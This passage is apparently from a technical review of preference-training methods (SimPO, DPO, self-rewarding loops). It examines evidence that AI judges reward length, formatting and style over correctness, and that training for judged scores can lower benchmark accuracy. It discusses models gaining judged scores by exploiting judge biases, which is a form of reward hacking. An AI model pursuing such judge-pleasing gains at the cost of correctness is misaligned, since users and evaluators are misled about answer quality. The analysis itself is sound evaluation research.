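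The Gemma model also provides the only human check on the judged gains. Meng and colleagues submitted it to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranked 25th, up from 36th for the original model, and was the highest-ranked model under 10 billion parameters at the time. People therefore also preferred the answers produced after AI-labelled training, which is hard to explain if the whole gain came from exploiting the judge.

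The judge probably overstated the improvement. Human voters ranked the Gemma model 25th, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17 points higher than that of the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Style can sway human voters too, so a better rank does not establish that the answers were more accurate.

### Later work on offline methods

Researchers are still looking for offline methods with a better tradeoff. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, propose Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), which gives less weight to preference pairs that look unreliable. For each batch, the method nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average lead of preferred responses over rejected ones. Pairs whose lead shrinks a lot then count for less in the real update.

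On Mistral-7B-Instruct, GAPO had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 35.7% and a GSM8K accuracy of 40.3%, compared with 32.1% and 36.6% for SimPO and 26.8% and 41.8% for DPO. On the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GAPO had the highest score of the five methods on both tests. Cho and colleagues do not list the starting models' GSM8K scores in this comparison, so it shows that GAPO loses less accuracy than SimPO but not how much it loses.

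Their baselines include SimPO on the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, with the same 22.0% win rate that Meng and colleagues reported but a GSM8K accuracy of 53.0% instead of 31.54%. DPO's accuracy is 55.5% instead of 38.67%. The identical win rates suggest that the models, or at least the chat results, are the same ones. If so, a different GSM8K setup was enough to add 21 points to SimPO's score, more than the 14.8 points this model reportedly lost with SimPO. The gap between DPO and SimPO also shrank from 7.1 points to 2.5. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two papers' scores are within two points of each other for DPO and SimPO but differ by 5.6 points for R-DPO. The size of the loss on the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B is therefore in doubt, and without a starting score in the new setup, it is unclear whether there was a loss at all.

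Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, take an approach closer to the SFT remedy. The main part of their loss, MMPO, raises the probability of both answers in a pair, with most of the weight on the winner. A second part widens the gap between them, as DPO does. They trained four models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters and plotted each model's win rate against its average score on ten multiple-choice tests, which did not include GSM8K. Each win rate compares the trained model with its own starting version and is averaged over two AI judges.

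MMPO did well in the small models. At each method's highest win rate, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 67.3% with MMPO and 51.5% with DPO, and almost the same average on the ten tests. The advantage did not carry over to 8 billion parameters, the size at which Meng and colleagues had found the large mathematics loss. At that size, DPO had a higher win rate (64.5% against 63.4%) and a higher test average (57.4% against 54.8%). Najafi and Fyshe note that memory limits forced them to train only a small set of added weights in the 8-billion-parameter model.

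Najafi and Fyshe could not reproduce SimPO's lead over DPO at any size. This may be because they tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. SimPO needs a larger $\beta$ than DPO because it uses averages per token, which are much smaller than the totals DPO uses.

The same issue affects a much larger comparison. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used 20 variants of DPO to train Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with five random seeds for each variant. The training pairs were the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and the main test was GSM8K. After correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

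Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. To meet the target margin with those values, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 5, which makes its tokens on average about 150 times as probable. Meng and colleagues' Llama settings required a factor of 1.75. Practically no pair can meet Li's target, so every pair continues to influence the model at nearly full strength throughout training. The result is a good reason to be careful about using SimPO with borrowed settings, but it isn't a good estimate of what the method can do.

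SimPO's rank also reversed with model size. In a separate comparison of eight methods, Li found that SimPO ranked last among the offline methods at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion it ranked first, with a GSM8K accuracy of 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO, 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 75.8% for the untrained model.

Part of this reversal comes from answer format. Li's main scorer accepts only answers in a prescribed form. At 7 billion parameters, switching to a more flexible scorer lowered SimPO's result by 4.9 points, to about 80.9%, and raised that of supervised fine-tuning by 3.9 points, to about 80.3%. Nearly all of SimPO's nine-point lead therefore depends on the scorer.

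In Li's experiments, training on preference pairs about arithmetic raised the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy by eight to ten points with both DPO and SimPO, and scores on three general reasoning tests barely changed. Neither loss function is therefore inherently bad for arithmetic. The experiments had no judge-scored test, so they cannot show a tradeoff between chat and mathematics.

Among the 20 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, ORPO and DPOP had the highest averages, at 53.9% and 53.6%, compared with 49.8% for DPO. Pal and colleagues designed DPOP to remedy likelihood displacement. Both methods include a term that keeps the winning answer probable. Neither lead over DPO was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though each would have been significant in a study that compared only that method with DPO.

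## Models trained on their own judgments

In the SimPO experiments, a separate reward model ranked the answers and stayed fixed during training. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used no separate reward model. Their model writes answers, grades them itself and trains on the grades, so a round that improves the model may also make it a better judge in the next round. But if the model grades some feature too highly, that feature will become more common in its answers, and nothing outside the loop corrects the error.

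### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people also ranked the answers. They added 1,630 examples of judging. To make these, they had a fine-tuned model grade Open Assistant answers and kept the grades that agreed with the human rankings. Each round of self-rewarding then has four steps:

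1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts in the style of Open Assistant.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5. It does this three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Another AI judge, Anthropic's Claude 2, compared successive checkpoints to decide when to stop each round.

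The grading prompt awards one point each for relevance, substantial coverage of the question, usefulness, clear organization in the voice of an AI assistant, and expert, engaging quality. None of these explicitly requires the answer to be correct, so a tidy solution with a wrong final number could earn most of the points. On held-out Open Assistant answers, the model's grades agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs before self-rewarding and 81.7% after two rounds. That agreement is decent for general chat, but it does not establish that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones in mathematics.

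### Scores after each round

Yuan and colleagues count the initial fine-tuning as their first iteration, so their "Iteration 3" model went through two rounds of self-rewarding. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are not adjusted for response length.

| Test | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Change in round 1 | Change in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 | +5.44 | +5.06 |
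| GSM8K | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 | −0.98 | −1.59 |
| MMLU | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| ARC-Easy | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 | −3.30 | −2.49 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 | −3.00 | −1.38 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 | −0.72 | −0.98 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 | −2.41 | −1.21 |

Scores on SIQA and PIQA, two other tests of everyday reasoning, fell in both rounds, for total losses of 3.7 and 2.1 points respectively. The score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose by 0.8 points. Overall, scores fell in both rounds on seven of the nine answer-key tests, while the win rate doubled.

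The model in the "Before" column is the right baseline for measuring the effect of self-rewarding, because self-rewarding started from that model. Yuan and colleagues instead compare the self-rewarding models with the Llama 2 base model, which scored 56.8% on GSM8K, and with a model fine-tuned only on the human-written answers, which scored 50.7%. They conclude that the models mostly maintained their performance, and by that comparison there was no loss in mathematics.

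On GSM8K, the model went from 795 correct answers to 761, a drop within sampling error. The 5.8-point drop on ARC-Easy, which has about 2,400 questions, is too large to be due to chance.

The ARC result is harder to interpret, though, because the evaluators scored the multiple-choice completion tests by likelihood. Yuan and colleagues caution that their training optimizes something quite different, so these scores may not reflect the model's true capability. The caution does not apply to GSM8K or Natural Questions, where the model writes its answer. But Natural Questions requires an exact match with a reference answer, so a wordier model might lose points without having forgotten anything.

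GSM8K scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with preference training. Adding the 1,630 judging examples to the initial fine-tuning raised accuracy from 50.7% to 60.3%, a gain almost four times as large as the later loss. Each example contains a written justification followed by a score, which may have taught the model to work through a problem before answering.

On MT-Bench's mathematics questions, the model's score from GPT-4 rose from 3.05 out of 10 before self-rewarding to 3.30 after one round and 3.50 after two, while its GSM8K accuracy fell each time. There were only ten questions and their follow-ups, so the rise could be noise. It would also be expected if GPT-4 rewarded clearer explanations and missed some of the errors in them, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' trial.

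### Thinking LLMs: a judge that sees only the response

*Thinking LLMs* (2024), from researchers at Meta, the University of California, Berkeley and New York University, returns to using a separate judge. Its method, Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), prompts Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write its thoughts before its response. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight outputs, removed the thoughts and had the judge, usually ArmoRM, score only the responses. They then used DPO to train the model on the full outputs, so a style of thinking became more probable when it led to responses that the judge scored highly.

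The researchers tried a generic prompt, which leaves the content of the thoughts open, and a specific one, with instructions to draft a response and evaluate it. As a control, they trained the same model in the same way without thoughts.

Before training, the generic thinking prompt lowered the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.9% to 17.3%. After training, the version with the specific prompt reached 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for the control. On Arena-Hard, the starting model scored 20.6%, the best TPO model 37.3% and the control 33.0%. The two TPO results come from different training rounds, and the model that scored 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2 scored 33.7% on Arena-Hard. Most of the improvement came from preference training itself, since the control gained 23.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.6 for the TPO model.

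For GSM8K, the researchers used the original problems and a version that added an instruction to output only the number.

| Model | Training prompts | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 79.2 | 69.7 |
| Control, round 4 | Synthetic | 77.6 | 51.3 |
| Starting model with thought prompt | | 77.1 | 57.2 |
| TPO, generic, round 4 | Synthetic | 78.2 | 21.4 |
| TPO, generic, round 4 | UltraFeedback | 78.5 | 10.2 |
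| TPO, specific, round 4 | UltraFeedback | 70.6 | 43.4 |

The main text of *Thinking LLMs* emphasizes the number-only results and concludes that the training setup is unsuited to mathematics. But on the original problems, both generic TPO models scored slightly higher than the thought-prompted starting model, and the control lost only 1.6 points. A model could not score 78.5% on these problems if it had lost most of its arithmetic ability.

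The number-only test measures both arithmetic and instruction-following. The researchers noticed that the starting model kept writing out calculations after being instructed not to, which presumably helped it reach 69.7%. A trained model that followed the instruction more strictly would lose that help. It could still calculate in its thoughts, but the generic thoughts shrank during training from an average of 815 characters to 314. The specific thoughts shrank from 2,125 to 1,494, which still left much more room for calculation. The specific model also did much better on the number-only test. This suggests that the generic models had moved their calculations into the response, where the instruction prohibited them. The researchers do not report how often each model wrote out its calculations, so this explanation can't be confirmed.

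The specific model's loss is harder to dismiss. This version had the highest judged scores, but it solved 70.6% of the original problems, 8.6 points (about 113 problems) below the untouched starting model. Some of the loss may come from a fault in the thinking format. The researchers saw models repeatedly draft and evaluate their answers, and sometimes finish with a wrong answer or none. They also had more trouble keeping the specific model's output in a form their program could split into thoughts and response.

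### Mathematics prompts, judging errors and length

*Thinking LLMs* attributes the mathematics results to its setup, in which only 2.2% of the training instructions concerned mathematics and the judge could not reliably evaluate the answers. Yuan and colleagues similarly point to the Open Assistant prompts, which have little to do with the skills that the answer-key tests measure.

A shortage of mathematics prompts explains why a model would fail to improve at mathematics, but not why it would get worse. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds, with 4,000 general prompts per round. GSM8K accuracy went from 49.4% to 49.8% and MMLU from 59.7% to 59.5%. They attribute the lack of change to a small learning rate and to training data that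 was not closely related to the tests. Since another team uses unrelated training data to explain a loss, something else must determine whether training on general prompts does damage. The learning rate is a plausible candidate, because Zhou and colleagues used $5\times10^{-7}$, half the initial rate in Yuan and colleagues' run.

Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the judge cannot check answers. They tested their models as judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences that includes reasoning problems. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and Mistral-7B-Instruct about 60%. Yet neither model lost accuracy on GSM8K when it trained on its own judgments. The effects of nearly random labels mostly cancel out, so a very poor judge may harm arithmetic less than a better one that consistently prefers the wrong thing.

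One consistent preference was for longer answers. Over the three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct, answers on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 1,549 characters to 2,871. The raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%. In the original experiment on Llama 2 70B, answers grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and the raw win rate rose by a similar amount. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. They also did their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts and increasingly favoured the later models over a fine-tuned baseline. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but length can sway people too.

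Self-rewarding can raise judged scores without making answers much longer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) changed how training pairs are selected. The winner was the shortest answer with a score near the top, and the loser was the longest with a score near the bottom. With this rule, four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 25.5% to 35.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, while the average answer grew only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters.

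The full method also trains the model's judging by having it compare pairs of its own judgments and learn from the ones it prefers. This brought the win rate to 39.4% with almost no change in response length, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 24.2% to 29.1%. But gains in AlpacaEval's mathematics category were slight, and the judge became less discriminating. In the first round, when two judgments gave different scores, the model preferred the higher one 63% of the time. By the second round it did so 98% of the time, and the judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds. Their main results include no tests graded against an answer key, so it is unclear from them whether the better chat scores came with losses on such tests.

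Longer answers do not explain the losses on tests graded against an answer key well. Mistral-7B-Instruct nearly doubled the length of its chat answers without losing accuracy on GSM8K, and likelihood-scored tests such as HellaSwag do not involve a written answer that could get longer. In self-rewarding models, the judged gains and the answer-key losses probably have different causes. Longer answers probably caused much of the judged gains in the runs that did not control for length.

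### Later self-judging methods

Newer versions of the loop are meant to make the model's judgments more reliable or its training pairs more informative. Zhou and colleagues noticed that a DPO-trained model can judge answers in two ways, through the grading prompt or through the reward implied by DPO, which is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model. In ordinary self-rewarding, the two disagreed on about half of the pairs. Their method, SCIR, trains the two to agree, runs DPO only on pairs where they do, and penalizes length in later rounds.

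Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, address a different problem. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and the gap in quality between winners and losers shrank ninefold over the rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They trace the consequence through the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair, which gives the direction and size of each update:

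$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l))\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

If the two answers have nearly the same internal representation, the two terms in the square brackets nearly cancel, and the model learns little from the pair. Very similar pairs also carry the highest risk of likelihood displacement. The remedy is to draw losing answers from the original model as well as the current one, and winning answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead.

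Both teams report GSM8K scores alongside the judged scores. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled, but the two teams used different GPT-4 versions as judges, so only changes within a run are comparable.

| Run | AlpacaEval 2 | Answer length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, self-rewarding | 23.5 → 24.0 | 1,549 → 2,871 | 49.4 → 49.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR | 22.1 → 35.0 | 1,576 → 2,161 | 49.2 → 48.9 |
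| Llama-3.1-8B, self-rewarding | 8.7 → 19.9 | 1,324 → 1,882 | 53.0 → 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporal | 8.7 → 27.9 | 1,324 → 2,063 | 53.0 → 56.3 |

The steady losses of the 2024 experiment did not recur. SCIR's win rate rose 13 points, while its GSM8K score changed by about four problems. In the Llama-3.1 runs, accuracy rose on GSM8K, ARC, TruthfulQA and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. These gains are modest. The model trained with the temporal method solved about seven more HumanEval problems than the starting model, and the usual doubt about UltraFeedback's prompts applies to the TruthfulQA result. The starting model was also a lightly fine-tuned base model, and models of that kind sometimes gained on GSM8K in Meng and colleagues' experiments too.

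Both versions of the loop reached higher chat scores when Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own grades with those of Auto-J 13B, a stronger outside judge. They did not report these runs' results on tasks graded against an answer key.

A theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), studies a simpler loop in which the reward is the log-probability that the current model $\pi_t$ gives to its own answer. Putting this reward into the known solution of the standard objective shows what such a loop can and cannot do:

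$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_t(y\mid x)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling gives 0.77 and 0.23, so the model becomes more confident in the answer that was already more likely. Accuracy on sampled answers rises if the more likely answer is usually right and falls if it is usually wrong, but nothing in the loop tests which is the case. A grading prompt may do better, since a model can sometimes recognize an error it would make when answering, but it is still limited by the model's existing knowledge.

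*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies self-rewarding to mathematics. It has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers and applies DPO step by step, but the preference labels still come from the model.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, also give the model outside evidence. They train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on a mix of three kinds of data. For reasoning problems, a program checks the model's answers. For sets of answers with a known preference ranking, the model is rewarded for reproducing that ranking. For open-ended prompts, the model grades its own answers. They argue that without the external preference data, a model might learn to exploit the weaknesses of its own judging.

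URPO scored higher than a baseline that used a separately trained reward model, both on AlpacaEval (44.84 against 42.24) and on a group of reasoning tests (35.66 against 32.66). It also became a slightly better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench. These scores compare two finished models, so they don't measure how much either gained or lost from its starting point. But they do show that a model can grade its own chat answers without falling behind on reasoning, at least when a program grades the reasoning.

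## SOS-Bench: what judges reward compared with what answer keys measure

The SimPO and self-rewarding experiments each tested a few training methods on a handful of benchmarks with answer keys. In 2024, Feuer and colleagues asked more generally whether models that do better with an AI judge also do better on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety. They also ran two experiments on the judges themselves and concluded that judges weight style more heavily than factual accuracy and safety. The judges they used date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is partly historical, and some of the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

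### What SOS-Bench contains

SOS-Bench, short for Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark, combines 19 existing answer-key benchmarks in three groups.

| Group | Largest or best-known tests | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, most of LiveBench | 22,550 |
| Instruction-following | IFEval, part of LiveBench | 740 |
| Safety | BBQ (social bias), SALAD-Bench, JailbreakHub | 129,090 |

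The "world knowledge" group also covers mathematics, coding and reasoning. Larger tests count for more in each group's score. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, supplies more than half of the knowledge questions, while the dedicated mathematics tests supply about 5%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost roughly 18 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test, after SimPO training. If a model lost that much on all the mathematics tests and nothing elsewhere, its knowledge score would drop by only about one point, so a small change in this score can hide a large loss in one skill.

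Feuer and colleagues use the three groups as rough measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They count one model as better aligned than another only if it scores higher on all three. They acknowledge that honesty involves more than knowledge, since a model can still misstate a fact it has learned.

### Scores before and after DPO

Feuer and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. Supervised fine-tuning used Tulu (a mixture of instruction datasets) for one version, Magpie (conversations that an existing chat model generated) for another, and UltraChat for the third.

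| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0) | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6) | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) |

In all three cases, the judged score rose and the knowledge score fell. A drop of 1.8 points is about 400 questions, too many to be explained by the choice of questions, and even the 1.0-point drop is slightly larger than the expected sampling error. The instruction-following changes are all within sampling error because that group has so few questions. The Magpie model's five-point gain in safety is well outside sampling error, so DPO did improve something that an answer key could measure.

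The size of the judged gain is a poor predictor of the size of the knowledge loss. The Magpie and UltraChat models both lost 1.8 points on knowledge, although one gained five times as much on Arena-Hard as the other. If models lost knowledge in fixed proportion to their gains in judged quality, their losses would have differed.

The UltraChat row is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of training methods, Feuer and colleagues list the same starting model with an Arena-Hard score of 4.36 instead of 9.2, and the DPO model with a safety score of 46.8 instead of 48.5. By those figures, the judged score rose by 9.4 points and safety fell by 1.1. The mismatch may have arisen because they evaluated two UltraChat models, one of their own and one they downloaded.

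Those two UltraChat models scored 18.5 and 14.1 on LiveBench, a larger gap than any of the knowledge losses. The chat template matters even more. When Feuer and colleagues used an unsuitable template with a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on another dataset, WizardLM, the model's LiveBench average fell from 22.8 to 12.5. LiveBench is only a small part of the knowledge score, but a modest formatting problem after DPO could plausibly account for a loss of one or two points. Random noise is an unlikely cause because all three models lost knowledge, but a formatting problem could affect all three in the same way.

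The starting models are better evidence that judges and answer keys can disagree. Before DPO, the Magpie model scored 18.0 on Arena-Hard and the Tulu model scored 4.3. Yet the Tulu model was ahead by 1.9 points on knowledge, 7.2 on instruction-following and 6.7 on safety. Neither model had gone through preference optimization, so it cannot explain this disagreement. Feuer and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on larger datasets did better in all three groups, while Arena-Hard scores did not follow this trend.

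The paper also compared five preference methods on the UltraChat model. IPO had the highest Arena-Hard score, at 15.7, and the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction-following. ORPO, which includes an SFT term, raised the knowledge score from 23.2 to 23.6 and also raised the instruction-following and Arena-Hard scores, but it lowered the safety score by 4.8 points. None of the five methods improved on the starting model in all three of knowledge, instruction-following and safety.

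### Asking the judge to score five criteria

To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the Arena-Hard judging prompt so that the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They calculated each tested model's score on every criterion, then measured how closely these scores tracked the overall scores across models. The table gives the average for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

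| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges weight the criteria very unequally, with style and completeness far ahead of the rest. This is possible, but the same judge gave all the scores in a single response. It may have formed a general impression of each answer and scored the criteria to match, which psychologists call a halo effect. This could also make style the closest match to the overall verdict, because a judge can adjust a style score freely, while an answer's facts put some limit on its correctness score.

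The style score seems to have measured something other than style as the prompt defined it. The prompt instructed judges to mark down long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. The Magpie model after DPO had the highest overall score, and its style score must also have been at or near the top, because the two scores had a correlation of 0.999. But this model's sample answer in Feuer and colleagues' paper opens by calling the user's question a fantastic idea, continues almost entirely in lists, and ends by wishing the user good luck.

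The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Including both a model that is bad at everything and one that is good at everything pushes every correlation towards one, which makes the difference between 0.999 and 0.881 hard to interpret.

The judges' verdicts on individual answers were much less predictable. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) repeated the five-criterion setup and tried to predict each verdict from its five scores. The scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o mini and 55% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model, they explained 29% with reasoning on and about 10% with it off, though some of that shortfall may come from the 13% to 17% of cases in which the program could not extract this judge's scores. After the verdicts went through Arena-Hard's ranking formula, the criteria explained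 99.8% of the variation between models. Model scores can therefore correlate almost perfectly even when the criteria explain individual verdicts poorly.

The 2025 paper also tested whether scoring all criteria at once had caused the problem, by having judges score correctness, conciseness or style alone. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. This makes it less likely that the scores within a response influenced one another. A halo effect is still possible, because a polished answer can sway a judge asked only about correctness. Some later work, including *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), has judges assess one criterion at a time as a precaution against halo effects.

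A better test is to change the presentation, keep the content fixed, and see which scores change. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) did this for research ideas with four general-purpose judges. Clarity scores changed most, which is reasonable, but feasibility scores were also among the most affected. How an idea is written should barely affect whether anyone can carry it out, so this is fairly direct evidence that presentation affects judgments of substance.

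People have the same tendency, and strong correlations between criteria are not enough to show it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI judges with trained human raters of student essays. Raw correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the AI judges and from 0.54 to 0.74 for one group of human raters. Much of this correlation is legitimate, since a student who organizes an essay well often writes good sentences too. The researchers removed the part that overall essay quality could explain. The AI judges then appeared to have more halo on average than the human raters across different essay collections, but when both scored the same essays on the same traits, the human raters appeared to have more.

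In the five-criterion experiment, these judges' style scores ranked the models in almost the same order as their overall scores did, but this doesn't establish whether style determined the verdicts.

### Changing the answers

In the other judge experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers being judged, which avoids relying on the judge's own account of its criteria. They took answers from the Magpie model after DPO, made one kind of change to all of them, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The researchers introduced the factual errors by hand, changing one important fact in each answer, and used GPT-4o mini to make the other changes.

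| Change | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| Compression | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These are percentages of the original score. A model that scored 40 would drop to 34.8 with the wrong facts, 14.8 after compression and 1.6 with the sarcasm.

The gap between 13% and 96% is large, but the changes also differ greatly in size. In the published example, a user asks for help building a chatbot that can answer questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. The original answer has several sections, and the "wrong" version changes one bullet point near the end to recommend leaving the extracted data in inconsistent formats. The rest is still usable. The sarcastic version follows an instruction to be rude and try to annoy the reader, and it mocks the user in nearly every line. Many people would also choose a polite answer with one bad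 bullet point over the sarcastic one.

The compression prompt told GPT-4o mini to remove helpful tips, commentary and code comments, although Feuer and colleagues describe the rewriting as leaving factual claims in place. In the chatbot example, the first step of the compressed plan no longer names any libraries to choose from. A judge could reasonably mark it down as less complete, so the 63% loss mixes a preference for length with a response to missing content.

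The repetitive answers complicate the claim that the judge puts style first. The judging prompt listed diverse vocabulary as part of good style, yet removing it lowered the score less than adding one wrong fact did. This may be because the rewriting was mild, as it was in the printed example. In another test, Feuer and colleagues added references to a different model's answers to try to impress the judge. That model's score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary. The judge, GPT-4o mini, evidently did not reward every superficial sign of quality.

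A fairer comparison would vary the number and seriousness of the errors, and ask people to judge the same altered answers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) did something similar to the first part by inserting varying numbers of false statements into the reasoning that accompanied an answer. Judges became less likely to accept the answer, but adding more false statements had no consistent further effect. The position of the false statements mattered more. In one setting, Qwen3-8B accepted 61% of answers when the false statements came at the start and 86% when the same statements came at the end. The error in the chatbot example may therefore have drawn a smaller penalty because it came late.

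A model whose answers were all altered to contain an important error still kept 87% of its judged score. Training that introduced occasional errors but made answers friendlier or more complete could therefore raise that score.

### Correlations between leaderboards

Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models on four leaderboards and found a correlation of 0.51 between Arena-Hard and LiveBench. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Chatbot Arena's correlations with the answer-key collections were also moderate, at 0.65 for LiveBench and 0.68 for HELM, so AI judges were not the only source of the gap between judged and answer-key results.

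With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.51, and from 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81. Larger samples show much closer agreement. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024), which Feuer co-wrote, evaluated 40 models and found that its scores had correlations of 0.88 with Arena-Hard and 0.91 with Chatbot Arena.

Both sets of figures can be right, because correlations shrink when the models are similar in ability. If $r$ is the correlation across a wide range of models, and a narrower group has only a fraction $u$ of the original spread in scores, the expected correlation in the narrower group is

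$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

This assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. With $r = 0.88$ and a third of the spread, $r'$ is 0.53, close to the value for the eight leading models. White and colleagues' sample included models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test can distinguish them. Versions of a single model before and after training differ much less, so the lower correlation is more relevant to them.

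Arena-Hard's agreement with human votes also holds in a larger sample. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) ranked 23 models and found a rank correlation of 0.905 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, with the human votes adjusted for style. Averaging each model's Arena-Hard rank with its rank on IFEval, a test that code can check, raised the correlation to 0.946. IFEval thus added information about human preferences that the judge's scores lacked.

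When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's mostly technical questions with questions from popular internet forums, including a history forum, the ranking of models barely changed. Answer-key scores vary much more by subject. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, had the highest reasoning score among LiveBench's 15 leading models, at 72.3%, but scored only 40.9% on language tasks. If a judge ranks models in much the same order whatever the subject, its ranking will be a poor guide to such differences.

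### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Some newer judges still favor formatted answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted answer minus the share in which it chose the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

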